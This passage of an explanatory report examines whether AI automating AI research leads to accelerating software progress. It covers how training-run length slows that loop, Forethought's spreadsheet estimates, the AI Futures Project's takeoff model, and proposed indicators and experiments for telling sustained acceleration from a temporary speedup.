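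It first assumes that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, which means a $k$ of one fifth in the simple model above. When each cycle also includes a training run, the company has to halve the length of the run to double the pace. It can do this by using one doubling of training efficiency to finish sooner instead of to make the model smarter. The pace then doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, $k$ falls to one sixth, and the acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining has a much larger effect in the extreme case where a single doubling of software would have doubled the pace, because two doublings are then needed instead of one.

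Forethought also ran a spreadsheet model that starts when AI has just automated all of AI research and software is improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months pass before the model's software level goes to infinity:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
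| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long here, much more than 20%. The first calculation assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, whereas in the spreadsheet full automation arrives while runs still take one or three months. Retraining therefore slows the process most if automation comes suddenly.

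The loop still accelerates in both calculations, so retraining affects the timing. The delay could be longer if companies can't shorten training runs by spreading them over more chips, and shorter if they can keep improving a model after its main training run. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added training time to its takeoff model, having left it out of every earlier version, and got a somewhat slower takeoff. The project warns in a note that there may be similar factors it hasn't thought of yet.

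### What would separate the cases

The pace of progress takes a while to become informative. In the simple model, the pace after one year is 1.43 times its starting value if $k$ is 0.3, and 0.77 times if $k$ is −0.3. The first figure is 1.9 times the second, and the upper end of METR's confidence interval for the speedup at Anthropic was also 1.9 times the lower end.

Measuring the loop's separate parts could give an answer sooner. If each point on the capabilities index began to add 15% or 20% to research productivity, instead of 9%, that would make self-sustaining acceleration more likely, even before the scores began to rise faster. To estimate $r$ properly, researchers need to know how companies divide their research spending among staff, experiments and the compute that runs AI researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no public data on how much goes to running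 AI researchers.

Knowing which parts of the work AI improves would also help. If AI only improved things that take little compute to check, such as kernel speed, that would suggest a temporary speedup. The gains would be more likely to continue if AI also found better model architectures, which take a lot of compute to test. Shorter training runs would be another sign of continuing gains, since they would remove the constraint that Forethought describes.

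Sarma and colleagues suggest two events that should make people reconsider long forecasts: AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either event would show that the old regime is ending, but the sign of $k$ would remain uncertain, because a company could automate most of its research and still find that its AI was improving more slowly than ideas were getting harder to find.

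Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments than wait for more historical data. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and compare how many useful algorithms they find, which would show how far extra labor can make up for limited compute. It could also test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. The most informative version of this test requires a frontier training run, which only a few companies could carry out.
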